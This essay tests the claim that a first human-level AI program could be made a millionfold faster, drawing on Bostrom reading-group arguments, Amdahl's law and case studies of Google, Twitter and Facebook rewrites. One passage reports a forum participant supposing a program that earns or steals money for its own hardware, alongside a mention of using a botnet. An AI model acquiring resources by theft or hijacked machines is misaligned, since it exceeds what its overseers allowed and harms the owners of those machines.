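# How much faster an AI program could run once rewritten for large-scale hardware, and how its variants would multiply

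## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

The speed-up argument predicts what will happen after someone first builds an intelligent program. On this view, the first version will be slow and wasteful because its builders were only trying to make it work. Engineers will then rewrite it (change the implementation to use hardware better while keeping the same behavior), move it to large computer installations and run it thousands or even millions of times faster. Duplicating software costs almost nothing, so they can then make a great many copies, meaning identical running instances. They can also make variants, which differ from the original program in their code, configuration or weights (the numbers a trained model has learned).

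The claims about speed and multiplication need different evidence, because a program could become a million times faster without being copied, or run as a million copies that are each as slow as the original. A million slow clerks can process a huge number of separate forms in a morning, but they won't finish one long proof any sooner than the best of them would alone. Forecasts of this kind often switch from one claim to the other without making the change clear.

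### A factor of a million in two years

One unusually explicit version of the argument comes from an online reading group. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on machines that outstrip human thought, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran weekly discussions of it on the forum LessWrong, as The Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014) announced. The group's post on the chapter about speed of transition, *Superintelligence 6*, summarises Bostrom's model: intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. Hardware may have low recalcitrance, since a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. One participant in the group put numbers on this:

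1. The first program to succeed is a prototype. Human engineers optimise its code and gain a factor of 1,000, in perhaps two years.
2. The owners add hardware. If the program runs satisfactorily on $100 million worth of cloud computers, a large government able to spend $100 billion gains another factor of 1,000.
3. The two factors multiply to 1,000,000, in two years or less.
4. The owners can use the million to run the program faster or to run additional processes.

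In this argument, people do all the work, using ordinary tools and a large budget. The program does not need to improve itself, so the argument differs from recursive improvement, in which each system builds a better successor.

The first factor of 1,000 rested mostly on the commenter's own experience as a programmer. In database work, combining tables in advance had turned queries that he would give up on into queries that took a few seconds. A specialised algorithm had brought a similar gain with matrices consisting largely of zeros. His remaining example was a macro that ran a piece of code on 1,000 files. Unlike the other two, it didn't make the code faster, but only saved a person from starting it 1,000 times. He gave no before-and-after measurements for any of these examples, and each concerns a single operation rather than a whole program. They show that factors of 1,000 occur somewhere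 in software, but not how often they occur across an entire system.

The second factor depends on budgets. The commenter's condition was that the first set of hardware costs less than $1 billion or that the owners can get hold of other people's machines (he mentioned a botnet, a network of hijacked computers). If the first set costs $1 billion, a thousandfold expansion at constant prices costs $1 trillion. So the factor shrinks as the first system gets more expensive, and the expansion also requires that somebody has the machines to sell.

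Another participant asked why the developers would not have done much of this optimising before the program reached human level, and whether the commenter was assuming a sharp jump from a much worse previous system. The objection has some force. If cleaner code makes a program 1,000 times cheaper to run, a team with a somewhat less capable program can clean its code too and use the savings to catch up. Someone will probably make these gains before a program reaches human level. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* extends the same reasoning to hardware: where computers are cheap and helpful, and can partly stand in for good software, it would be surprising if a leading project were not already using a lot of them.

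The commenter answered that employers reward programmers first for getting some result, so programmers use whatever code a library offers and turn to performance once they have proved the concept. He conceded that the gain in any one project was a random variable and made no guarantees. The factor of 1,000 might not be available, he wrote, if developers created the first general system by writing some code to link six mature programs that other people had been improving for years.

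Defenders of a late, large gain could also posit a discontinuity. Perhaps systems below some threshold cannot use the extra resources, just as a program that can't read gets nothing from a library. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* suggested this, but noted that the forecaster would then have to explain the discontinuity by something other than the unused resources. The same participant considered a program that earns or steals the money for its own hardware, and thought this would matter much more for a small project, such as nine men in a basement, than for a government one.

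The objection still leaves room for some speedup, but a forecaster must now estimate how much inefficiency remains in the program when it first does the job. That amount will vary. Builders who have to spend heavily on computing to get their program working have more reason to optimize the code early than builders who got theirs working on a spare machine.

### Where the idea comes from

The reading group's question comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument depends little on speed, because the machine's advantage is that it designs better than people do, and it could do that slowly.

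In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the American researcher Ray Solomonoff observed that training a very intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next would cost very little, because one machine can rapidly pass the contents of its memory to another. He expected people to have built ten thousand duplicates within about ten years of the first machine with roughly human problem-solving ability, with a total capability close to that of the whole community of computer scientists. The duplicates become affordable because computing gets cheaper, not because the program is rewritten. The price of computing halves every four years at first, then every two once the artificial researchers match the human ones in number. His equations then run to infinity in a finite time, which he took as a sign that they break down near that point. At the four-year rate, a thousandfold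 fall in price takes about forty years. The reading-group commenter reached the same factor within two years by supposing a buyer who spends a thousand times as much.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits Good with the idea of an "intelligence explosion" and Solomonoff with that of a "speed explosion", in which faster processors lead to faster designers of processors. A footnote adds a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Chalmers treats the speed and intelligence explosions as logically independent, so either could happen without the other. The population version is still used in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, in which hundreds of millions of human-level systems automate AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

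In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) argues that if two programs give identical outputs for identical inputs, the faster one is not necessarily more intelligent. He also argues that the effect of extra computing depends on what it speeds up. If a program and its whole environment speed up together, the change shows only on an outside clock. If the owners use the extra computing to add more individuals, no individual thinks any faster. If only the program speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation. Its decisions should then improve, though perhaps only up to a limit, because a fixed amount of information is only so useful.

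A program moved to better hardware is in the last of these situations, because the laboratories, customers and other people's software around it carry on at the old pace. However, Hutter also notes that many AI algorithms give better answers with more computing, so an owner can trade some speed for quality. He adds that in realistic learning problems such algorithms tend to level off short of the best possible result.

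Solomonoff is more optimistic than Hutter about the gains from scale. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would raise its scientific output by much more than a factor of n, because the parts of one large machine have full and rapid access to each other, while human scientists are limited to exchanging ideas through speech. Hutter grants that a larger society can produce more inventions per year, but he sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result. Their claims are not quite comparable, since Solomonoff considers one large machine and Hutter considers many separate ones, and neither offers measurements.

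Bostrom's book supplied two terms that later forecasters use. A speed superintelligence is a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, only much faster. Hardware overhang means a stock of existing computers large enough to run a new AI program much faster, or in many copies, as soon as the program exists. The reading-group commenter used "hardware overhang" in a narrower sense. In his example, YouTube just barely runs on a computer with an 80486, an Intel processor from 1989. On a processor ten times as fast, or a computer with ten 80486s, the overhang is nine, because nine more instances can run alongside the first. Both computers can run the same number of instances, but the one with the faster processor could finish a single long calculation much sooner.

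### Three meanings of "faster"

Language models are a convenient case for describing that difference precisely. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and it produces an answer one token at a time. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, as opposed to training.

Serial speed is how fast one running program finishes one chain of steps. For a language model, it is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Throughput is the total work an installation finishes per second across all its users and copies. Latency is the delay between a request and its answer.

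An imaginary installation serves 200 users at once and gives each of them 50 tokens per second. Its serial speed is 50 tokens per second, and its throughput is 10,000 tokens per second. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds to write, and if the request first waits two seconds for its turn, the latency is 22 seconds. If the owner buys a second, identical installation, throughput doubles to 20,000 tokens per second and 400 users can be served at once. Each user still gets 50 tokens per second, so the answer still takes 20 seconds to write. The second installation can reduce latency only by shortening the wait before writing starts.

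In these terms, the million-fold argument fails at its fourth step. Better code reduces the computing that each step takes, so a gain of 1,000 there could in principle increase either serial speed or throughput, whichever the owner prefers. Buying 1,000 times as many machines of the same kind multiplies throughput, but it speeds up one chain of steps only as far as engineers can divide that chain among machines. A chain is hard to divide when each step needs the result of the one before. So even if both of the commenter's factors are accepted in full, throughput rises a million-fold, while serial speed rises a thousand-fold plus whatever dividing the chain among machines adds. The commenter did say that his approach assumed processes acting independently and in parallel, which fits a million copies well enough but not one program running a million times faster.

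### Amdahl's law and a ten-hour task

There is a further gap between the speed of a program and the speed at which work gets done. Computer engineers describe it with a rule named after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument at IBM in 1967. Suppose a share p of the original time goes to work that now runs s times faster. That share shrinks to p/s. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The new total is the sum of the two, and the gain for the whole is the old time divided by the new:

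gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the gain never exceeds 1/(1 − p). The part that nobody sped up sets the ceiling.

*Superintelligence 6* gives an example of this, though without the formula. If Google makes its search product 10% faster, and its employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves about 0.05% of its time and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times sooner. By the formula, even instantaneous search would speed up the company's work by a factor of only 1/0.995, or about half a percent. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose criticism the same post cites, argued more generally that if thought became faster, research would soon be held up by slower processes.

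An AI agent here is a language model that works through a job by writing text, running programs and reading the results. In a made-up example, an agent spends ten hours on a task: six generating tokens, three running tests and tools (such as compiling code or searching a database), and one waiting for people or outside systems. Real tasks will divide the time differently.

If token generation runs 15 times faster, the six hours spent on it fall to 0.4. The other four hours don't change, so the task takes 4.4 hours instead of ten, which is 2.3 times faster. Even if generation were instant, the task would still take four hours, which is 2.5 times faster.

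| What speeds up | Hours for the task | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Token generation, 2 times | 7 | 1.4 |
| Token generation, 15 times | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Token generation, without limit | 4 | 2.5 |
| Token generation and tools, 15 times | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Token generation and tools, without limit | 1 | 10 |

The last two rows matter because tests and tools are also software, which engineers can rewrite or run on better machines. That raises the maximum speedup from 2.5 to 10, and the hour of waiting prevents any further gain. For a million-fold gain on this task, the parts that were not sped up would have to fit into 36 milliseconds in total, which is too short for a person to notice a question.

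The formula holds the task fixed, so 2.5 is a ceiling for one way of working rather than for the job as such. A much faster model might work differently, reasoning at greater length and running fewer tests, or working out for itself what it would otherwise have asked a colleague. But that way of working has a slow part too, and the same formula applies to it.

This ceiling does not apply to throughput. With generation 15 times faster, the model is busy for only 0.4 of the 4.4 hours, so the same hardware could keep up to eleven such tasks going in rotation if the test machines and people can serve them all. Each task finishes 2.3 times as fast, while the model's hardware can handle 15 times as many tasks in a day.

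## How internet services changed when they were rewritten for large scale

Internet services are the closest precedent for speeding up an AI program by rewriting it for large-scale hardware. Small teams wrote the first versions quickly, and after the services became popular, engineers rewrote the code to run on thousands of machines. Several companies published figures from before and after. In most of these figures, throughput rose much more than latency fell, so the services could handle far more people, but each person's wait was only a few times shorter.

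### Google search, 1999 to 2009

Jeff Dean, an engineer who helped build Google's search system, compared its state in 1999 and 2009 in a keynote talk, *Challenges in Building Large-Scale Information Retrieval Systems*. Over those ten years the number of queries per day rose about 1,000 times and the number of pages in the index about 100 times. Processing power, meaning the number of machines multiplied by their speed, also rose about 1,000 times. The average wait for an answer fell from under a second to under a fifth of a second, or about five times. (Both of those are upper bounds, so the five is rough.)

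Queries and processing power both grew 1,000 times over the ten years to 2009, but each query in 2009 also had to cover 100 times as many pages. Dean says the work of searching the index is proportional to the number of queries times the number of documents. By that rule the work grew 100,000 times, which is 100 times more than processing power did. That factor of 100 would be the gain from better software, or about 1.6 times per year. This is inferred from his figures rather than measured, and it depends on the proportional rule being accurate.

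Much of the fivefold drop in latency came from moving Google's index from disk into memory. Google had divided the index into shards, each covering some of the pages and sitting on its own machine, and every query went to all the shards. Engineers added shards as the index grew and copies of each shard as traffic grew. With the index on disk, every word in a query required at least one disk seek per shard, and a seek takes milliseconds because the disk has to move a mechanical arm. In a 2026 interview for Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean recalled that with about 60 shards and 20 copies of each, a data center had 1,200 machines, and one copy of the whole index would fit in their combined memory. That calculation led Google to make the move in early 2001.

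After that, a single query used far more machines. In *Single Google Query uses 1000 Machines in 0.2 seconds*, Agarwal reported from Dean's keynote that the number rose from 12 to 1,000. The 12 is doubtful, because Dean's slides describe an increase from dozens of machines to thousands, and an index with 60 shards needs at least 60 machines per query.

Google added copies of its index to serve more users. Once it had enough of them, engineers could rearrange the same hardware so that each user got an answer sooner. Extra machines can therefore reduce latency as well as raise throughput, and a forecaster should allow for surprises of this kind. Still, over the whole decade, processing power grew a thousandfold while latency fell only to a fifth of what it had been.

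Latency improved by a factor of five, and a company that only wanted low latency could presumably have got more, because Google used part of its speed to give better answers. While the index was on disk, engineers had to limit the number of words they looked up. With the index in memory, they could expand a query of three or four words to 50, adding "cafe" and "bistro" to "restaurant", as Dean explained to Latent Space. Google continued to make this trade-off afterwards. In a later version of *Challenges in Building Large-Scale Information Retrieval Systems*, Dean (2015) put the average wait at under 0.15 seconds, about six times better than in 1999.

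In 1999 a changed web page could take months to appear in Google's search results. By 2009 it took minutes, which was about 10,000 times faster, and Dean reports in *Building Software Systems at Google and Lessons Learned* that it took tens of seconds by 2010. The old system rebuilt its index about once a month, and operators then waited for a quiet period and took some machines offline to copy the new version over. Most of the delay came from waiting for the next rebuild, and engineers could remove that wait by updating pages one at a time.

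Large jobs that divide cleanly also became much faster. The same 2010 talk has an example with 20 billion web pages, or about 400 terabytes. One computer reading 50 megabytes per second from disk needs about three months to get through them, and 1,000 computers need less than three hours. That is a speedup of nearly 1,000 for a single job, because no machine has to know what is on another machine's pages before it can read its own. (Programmers then have to handle communication between machines and recovery from failures, which Google eventually packaged into a shared system called MapReduce.)

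Google grew more slowly than the speed-up argument assumes. Its processing power rose a thousandfold over ten years, doubling every year, whereas the reading-group commenter described a government buying the same increase within two years. Google also made seven significant revisions to its software in that decade, rather than one great rewrite. Dean advised designing for about tenfold growth and planning to rewrite before reaching a hundredfold. By that rule, a program that is to grow a millionfold needs at least three successive designs, and engineers can't fully test any of them until the traffic arrives.

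### Twitter's move to the Java virtual machine

Twitter's early site ran on Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites in the Ruby language. During the 2010 World Cup, peaks of 2,000 tweets per second repeatedly made the service unstable, according to InfoQ's *Scaling Twitter to New Peaks*. Engineers had been optimising the old code, but traffic growth cancelled out each gain and they were running out of easy improvements. They decided to rebuild the site on the Java virtual machine (JVM), a program that runs software written in Java and related languages. In August 2013, the service handled 143,199 tweets in one second without trouble.

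Twitter states that a Rails machine could handle 200 to 300 requests per second and that a machine in the new system handled 10,000 to 20,000. This gain of 33 to 100 times is probably the most impressive number in the literature on rewrites, but other measures suggest a smaller improvement. Twitter's estimate for rewriting the code was a gain of more than ten times on the same hardware, and the number of machines serving the site fell by a factor of 5 to 12.

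These figures don't measure the same thing. The new system consisted of many small services, so a "request" in 2013 might cover only part of the work that a single Rails request did. The machines of 2013 may also have been faster. But traffic grew while the number of machines fell, so the traffic each machine handled must have risen by more than the figure of 5 to 12 suggests. Twitter doesn't give the traffic for the same machines in both years, which we would need to work out the true gain.

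Twitter changed its programming language and its architecture together, so nobody can properly divide the gain between them, though the mechanics help a bit. A Rails process handled one request at a time and could not start another while it waited for a database. To serve more users at once, operators ran more processes, each with its own copy of the program in memory. Aniszczyk's *Java at Twitter* shows that this left processor and memory at their limits while the network had capacity to spare. The JVM, the platform Twitter moved to, lets one process keep many requests in progress, but Twitter benefited from this only after its engineers had rewritten the code so that it no longer stopped to wait.

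Twitter increased its storage throughput entirely by changing its architecture. It had been writing every new tweet to one master database, a bottleneck that no change of programming language could have removed. Its engineers spread tweets over many databases, and according to Twitter, throughput rose in proportion to the number of databases.

The search page is a cleaner comparison because the change was narrower. In the spring of 2011 Twitter replaced the Rails program in front of its search engine with a Java server called Blender. The 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, fell from 800 to 250 milliseconds, and each machine could serve ten times as many requests. This was the second stage of a rewrite of search that had taken about a year in total.

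The old front end could only make synchronous calls, so it called one back-end service at a time and waited for each reply. Blender works out which services depend on which others and calls the independent ones together. Twitter's example has six services that Blender can call in three batches. If each service took 50 milliseconds (an invented figure), six calls in a row would take 300 milliseconds and three batches would take 150. Further gains would have to come from the services themselves, since the second batch needs the results of the first. Java's faster execution doesn't shorten the wait for a back end, so most of the latency gain probably came from the architecture. The gain may also be somewhat inflated, because searches about the tsunami in Japan had pushed latencies up the week before the launch.

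### Facebook's compiler

Facebook's case isolates the effect of better code, because the company kept its programs and replaced the software that runs them. Facebook wrote its site in PHP, a language that a program called an interpreter normally executes piece by piece, checking the type of data at each step. A program called HipHop instead translated the whole site into C++, which compilers turn into fast machine code. A small team worked on HipHop for two years before Facebook announced it in 2010. The announcement, *HipHop for PHP*, reported that processor use on the web servers had fallen by about half.

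Zhao, Proctor and colleagues (2012), in *The HipHop Compiler for PHP*, sent equal shares of real traffic to two clusters of servers, one with HipHop and one with the standard interpreter, and raised the traffic until the processors in both were fully busy. In August 2010 the HipHop cluster handled 2.5 times as many requests per second. By then the site had begun to use language features that the standard interpreter lacked, so the team kept an old version of HipHop as the new baseline. By December 2011 the current version handled 2.3 times as many requests per second as that baseline, for a combined gain of about 5.8 times. Facebook and other companies that adopted HipHop needed 4 to 6 times fewer servers.

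The same paper reports a result relevant to the reading-group commenter's anecdotes about database queries and sparse matrices. HipHop ran one small test program 260 times faster than the interpreter did, because the program only called an empty function repeatedly and HipHop removed the call. The average gain across all the test programs was 5.6 times, close to the figure for the real site. A forecast of the site's speedup based only on the 260-fold result would have been far too high.

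Facebook then replaced HipHop with HHVM, which translates code while it is running and so lets developers and production servers use the same system. HHVM was no faster at first, and *Speeding up PHP-based development with HipHop VM* (2012) describes a year spent trying to make it as efficient as HipHop. *Recent Development of HHVM* (Liu, 2017) reports a speedup of more than four times since the 2013 deployment. Individual improvements were modest. *HHVM JIT* (Ottoni, 2018) reports that the second generation of HHVM ran the site 21.7% faster than the first, and *HHVM Jump-Start* describes a later technique that added 5.4%.

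Multiplying Liu's fourfold gain by the earlier 5.8 gives a total of about 23 times over some nine years. No one measured that total on a single workload, and HHVM's undated documentation claimed only a ninefold gain in throughput for the two systems together.

| Case | Time taken | Throughput | Latency | Machines and cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google search, 1999–2009 | 10 years | 1,000 times the queries, on 100 times the pages | about 5 times lower | 1,000 times the processing power |
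| Twitter site, 2010–2013 | 3 years | 33–100 times the requests per machine | lower, no figure | 5–12 times fewer machines |
| Twitter search front end, 2010–2011 | about 1 year | 10 times the requests per machine | 3.2 times lower at the 95th percentile | half the processor load |
| Facebook's HipHop, 2008–2011 | about 4 years | 5.8 times per server | 2.5 times less processor time per request in 2010 | 4–6 times fewer servers |

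### What large installations cost in speed

A system designed for many machines has overheads that a program on one machine avoids, because its machines must send each other data, wait for each other and keep records in case one fails. In *Scalability! But at what COST?* (2015), Frank McSherry, Michael Isard and Derek Murray asked how much hardware such systems need to outperform a competent single-threaded program, which runs one sequence of instructions on one processor core. They called that amount of hardware the system's COST, for "configuration that outperforms a single thread".

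One of their tests ran PageRank, which ranks the members of a network, on a map of who follows whom on Twitter with about 1.5 billion links. A single thread on a laptop took about five minutes. Four well-known cluster systems, each with 128 cores, had published times of roughly four to fourteen minutes, and only one of them was faster than the laptop. Adding cores did make the cluster systems faster, but much of the work they split across those cores was their own overhead.

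This finding both supports and weakens the speed-up argument. A program already running on a big installation may contain so much waste that a good rewrite could cut its cost by a factor of 100 without any new hardware. But moving a program from one machine to many can also make it slower. The tests used graph problems, which need unusually heavy communication between machines, and the graphs fitted on a laptop. Google's index did not fit on any one machine, so the same comparison would have been impossible there.

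Then there is the problem of slow machines. If a request needs an answer from every one of many servers, it finishes when the last of them does. Jeff Dean and Luiz Barroso worked through the probabilities in *The Tail at Scale* (2013). Suppose that a server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes more than a second once in 100 requests. A user whose request involves only that server has a 1% chance of a long wait. With n servers, and slowness on one independent of slowness on the others, the chance that at least one of them is slow is

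1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a request must wait for answers from 100 servers, and each server takes more than a second 1% of the time, 63% of requests will take more than a second. With 1,000 servers, the scale of Google's in-memory index, practically every request would be slow. To keep slow requests to 1% at that scale, each server could be slow only about once in 100,000 times.

After 2001, Google had trouble for a while with routine maintenance jobs that started at random times on individual machines, because a query that touched thousands of machines nearly always found one of them busy. One remedy, which Dean describes for large batch jobs, is to start second copies of the last unfinished pieces and use whichever copy finishes first. This shortened jobs dramatically. Slow machines therefore don't put a fixed limit on what a large installation can do, but engineers have to build in such remedies before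 a thousand machines are much faster than 50.

### AI models as internet services

Companies now offer language models the way they offer search, with many users sharing a large installation, and the trade-off between total throughput and speed for each user has become sharper. In the 2026 Latent Space interview, Dean explained the trade-off in terms of energy. Multiplying two numbers on a chip takes about one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), while fetching one of the model's weights from the far side of the chip takes about 1,000. If the chip fetches a weight to serve one user, it uses about 1,001 picojoules per multiplication. If it serves 256 users together in a batch, it fetches the weight once and uses it 256 times, which reduces the energy to about 5 picojoules per multiplication.

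Batching therefore cuts the energy needed for each user's text by a factor of about 200, on these round numbers. But Dean adds that a batch of one would give the best latency, so an operator has to trade energy savings against speed.

*DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, covers 24 hours of service on an average of about 227 nodes, each a computer with eight AI chips. A node writing answers produced about 14,800 tokens per second. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so one node was writing around 700 answers at once. Over the day the service produced 168 billion tokens of output, or about 1.9 million per second, roughly 90,000 times the speed at which it wrote a single answer.

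DeepSeek could have given each user more speed by serving fewer users per node, at a higher price. The section on running one model across many machines covers how far an operator can take this.

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) put the energy for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. With a fixed supply of electricity, a company could answer 33 times as many prompts. This improvement was far faster than any in the table above, where Facebook took about four years to improve by a factor of 5.8. However, the program also changed during that year. Google credits most of the fall to changes in the models and only a small part to keeping machines busier. The factor of 33 therefore combines gains from rewriting with gains from switching to more efficient models, and a forecaster who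 also counts a separate gain from smaller models would count some of it twice. The figure is Google's own and measures energy rather than speed.

There is less evidence about speed per user in 2026. Dean's interviewer at Latent Space put the current speed at 100 tokens per second and asked whether 10,000 would be useful. Dean thought it would, because a model could write 1,000 tokens of code with 9,000 tokens of reasoning behind them. He also expected future hardware and software to have 20 to 50 times lower latency than today's, but gave no date. His prediction carries some weight because he is Google's chief AI scientist and influences what gets built, but he also has a commercial interest in promoting Google's products.

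### How far the precedent carries

Web services improved by large factors because their work comes in many small, independent pieces. One person's search doesn't depend on another's, and even a single search breaks up into a thousand lookups that machines can do at the same time. People also repeat each other's searches, so Google could answer 30 to 60% of queries from stored results, which let tens of machines do the work of hundreds or thousands. A long chain of reasoning has few independent pieces, and its conclusions are new, so stored results would help less.

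Some AI work resembles web traffic because it can be divided among separate copies of a program. A laboratory could have 10,000 copies each try a different variation of an experiment or a different approach to a proof. Google's thousandfold gains are a fair guide for such work, given comparable growth in hardware. The wait for a search result, which fell by a factor of 3 to 6, is a better guide to how much faster a single line of thought would run.

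The starting points also differ. Google's search engine was a university research project in 1997, and Twitter's site had been built quickly and had outgrown its tools. Today's AI models serve users in large batches on purpose-built chips, so much of the waste that was easy to remove is probably gone. A new kind of AI program, written by people who didn't expect it to work, could start out as wasteful as Twitter's site was. This seems to me the strongest reason to include a large speedup in the upper range of a forecast.

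The published cases are also a selected sample, because companies write up the rewrites that worked, and only services that had already succeeded had enough traffic to justify one. Zhao and colleagues' paper on HipHop illustrates this by listing other teams' results with PHP. One compiler that translated PHP to C gained a factor of 1.5 on a standard set of tests, and another performed about as well as the ordinary interpreter. An IBM project that ran PHP on a Java virtual machine gained 20 to 30% on a web-server benchmark. HipHop, the project people remember, had the largest gain, a factor of more than five.

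For a service that nobody has yet optimised, a forecaster may assume that throughput per machine will rise 5 to 10 times within one to four years, and perhaps 100 times after a decade of continual redesign. The assumed improvement in latency is a factor of 3 to 5. In the ten-hour task, the three hours of tests and tools most resemble web requests. Cutting them by a factor of 3 to 5 would shorten the task to between 7.6 and 8 hours, making it at most about 1.3 times faster, while the same test machines could serve 5 to 10 times as many agents.

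## How much faster better code makes a program on the same machine

Better code can only recover capacity that the old code wasted. This is why Facebook's compiler sped up one small test program 260 times but the whole site only about six times. An engineer can estimate this waste before rewriting anything, so this is one of the easier parts of the speed-up argument to check.

### Estimating the waste

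Engineers usually start with a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. As a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, if one routine takes 90% of the time, the rest of the program hardly matters yet. In the lecture's example, a program took almost five hours to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. That works out to about 8,400 processor clock cycles per simple operation. A modern processor can do several such operations in one cycle, so the program was very inefficient.

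The engineer then works out which resource sets the limit. A program has to do a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain number of bytes to and from memory. If the two can overlap, the shortest possible running time is the larger of

operations ÷ peak operations per second

and

bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second

Utilisation is this shortest time divided by the actual time. Better code that does the same work on the same machine can speed up a program by a factor of at most 1 divided by the utilisation.

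Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications and as many additions. In a teaching example from *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), a plain Python program took 21,042 seconds, or nearly six hours, to do this. It ran a little over 6 million operations per second on a machine with a peak of 836 billion. Gu calculates in *Algorithm Engineering* that Python reached 0.00075% of that peak, so perfect code could be about 130,000 times faster.

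Either memory or arithmetic can limit the program's speed, depending on how the programmer arranges the job. Suppose memory delivers 50 gigabytes per second (an invented figure). The three matrices, two inputs and one output, take up about 400 megabytes, so moving each number once takes under a hundredth of a second. The arithmetic takes at least 0.16 seconds, so arithmetic is the limit. But a program that fetches two numbers from memory for every multiplication moves about 1.1 terabytes, which takes 22 seconds, so memory becomes the limit.

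### From seven hours to under half a second

This multiplication is also the best-known example of how much faster ordinary code could run. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, started with a few lines of Python that took about seven hours on a machine with 18 processor cores. After they improved the program in six steps, it took 0.41 seconds.

| Change | Gain from this step | Total gain | What the step exploits |
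| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python to Java | 10.8 | 11 | less interpreting while the program runs |
| Java to C | 4.4 | 47 | translation to machine code in advance |
| Parallel loops | 7.8 | 366 | all 18 cores instead of one |
| Divide and conquer | 18.4 | 6,727 | fast memory close to the processor |
| Vectorization | 3.5 | 23,224 | instructions that act on several numbers at once |
| Hand-chosen vector instructions | 2.7 | 62,806 | the exact instructions of this Intel chip |

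Hennessey (2020) shows the same sequence in rounded form, as factors of 50, 7, 20 and 9.

The first two steps change only the language. On every pass through the loop, Python's interpreter, like PHP's, repeats checks that C's compiler makes once, before the program runs.

The third step splits the work among 18 cores but makes the program only 7.8 times faster, probably because the cores then spent much of their time waiting for memory. The fourth step reduces this waiting by making better use of each core's cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. A program that sweeps across whole rows and columns pushes numbers out of the cache before it has finished with them, and must fetch them again. The improved program does the same arithmetic in a different order, cutting the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache until it has finished with them. In Schardl's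 teaching version, swapping the order of the loops alone made the C program 6.5 times faster, because it could then read numbers in the order they are stored in memory.

Of the roughly 60,000-fold speedup, replacing Python with a faster language accounts for a factor of 47, and fitting the program to the hardware accounts for a further factor of about 1,300.

The speedup is also smaller if the goal is throughput. The Python program used one of the machine's 18 cores, so an owner with many matrices to multiply could have run 18 copies at once. If the copies didn't slow each other down, the tuned code would do about 3,500 times as much work per hour as all 18 together. The remaining factor of 18 only makes a single job finish sooner.

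Other programmers have found similar factors in similar code. Computer Enhance's *Python Revisited* speeds up a loop that only adds numbers from 0.006 additions per cycle to 52, a factor of more than 8,000. Compiled code can be wasteful too. In Pitr's *Optimizing matrix multiplication*, a simple C program compiled with optimisations took 480 seconds on matrices of the same size, while a tuned library took 2.6 seconds.

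These examples, like the reading-group commenter's anecdotes, are all single operations. Mytton, in *Paper notes*, reasonably asks how representative such cases are of what most programmers build. By Amdahl's law, if a slow loop takes 99% of a program's running time, making the loop 60,000 times faster makes the whole program just under 100 times faster. Leiserson and colleagues themselves expected gains from better software to be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns.

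### Why an AI model has less to gain

Running or training a language model consists largely of matrix multiplication, but almost nobody multiplies matrices in plain Python, so the example's speedup is a poor guide to how much AI programs could gain. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) reports a test in which a simple C program was 237 times faster than plain Python, while NumPy, a Python library that uses tuned routines, was about 3,000 times faster. A programmer can get the NumPy speedup by writing one line that calls the library.

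AI researchers work in the same way. They write in Python, but their code mostly selects the next routine for the chip to run. Specialists at the chip makers and AI laboratories have spent years tuning these routines, called kernels, for particular chips. A slow line of Python adds very little to the running time if it runs only once for every billion operations in a kernel.

Published utilisation figures give a rough ceiling for what is left. When Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024, on up to 16,000 Nvidia chips, it reported using 38 to 43% of the chips' peak arithmetic. At 40%, perfect code would gain

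1 / 0.40 = 2.5

The last version of Leiserson's program also ran at about 40% of its machine's peak. A modern training run therefore already starts at roughly the efficiency that the matrix program reached after a 60,000-fold speedup.

Engineers are also unlikely to achieve a factor of 2.5. Chips in a large training run must exchange results and wait for each other, and memory limits some operations no matter how good the code is. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would be a very good result, and it would make the program run 1.5 times as fast.

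A program can get past the ceiling in two ways. It can use less precise numbers, since Nvidia's chips of that generation can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. It can also use a method that needs less arithmetic. Both can make a program much faster, but both can also change what it computes, so a forecaster should count them with the gains from smaller and more efficient models rather than here.

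When a model writes text for users, the chips often reach a much lower share of their peak arithmetic speed because they are waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. This low utilisation isn't evidence of bad code. Memory bandwidth is the limit in that case, so an engineer who compares the program with peak arithmetic speed will overestimate how much faster better code could make it.

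Idle machines are a separate kind of waste. Mytton notes that even well-run cloud data centers reach only around 50% utilisation, where a machine counts as utilised if it has work to do, and that most systems are well below that. Keeping machines busy raises throughput without changing the program, but it doesn't make any single job run faster.

### AI systems as optimisers

The reading-group commenter assumed human engineers would do the rewriting. AI systems now do a good deal of it, and their published speedups range from 1% to 52-fold. Most of that variation probably comes from differences in the code they were given to improve.

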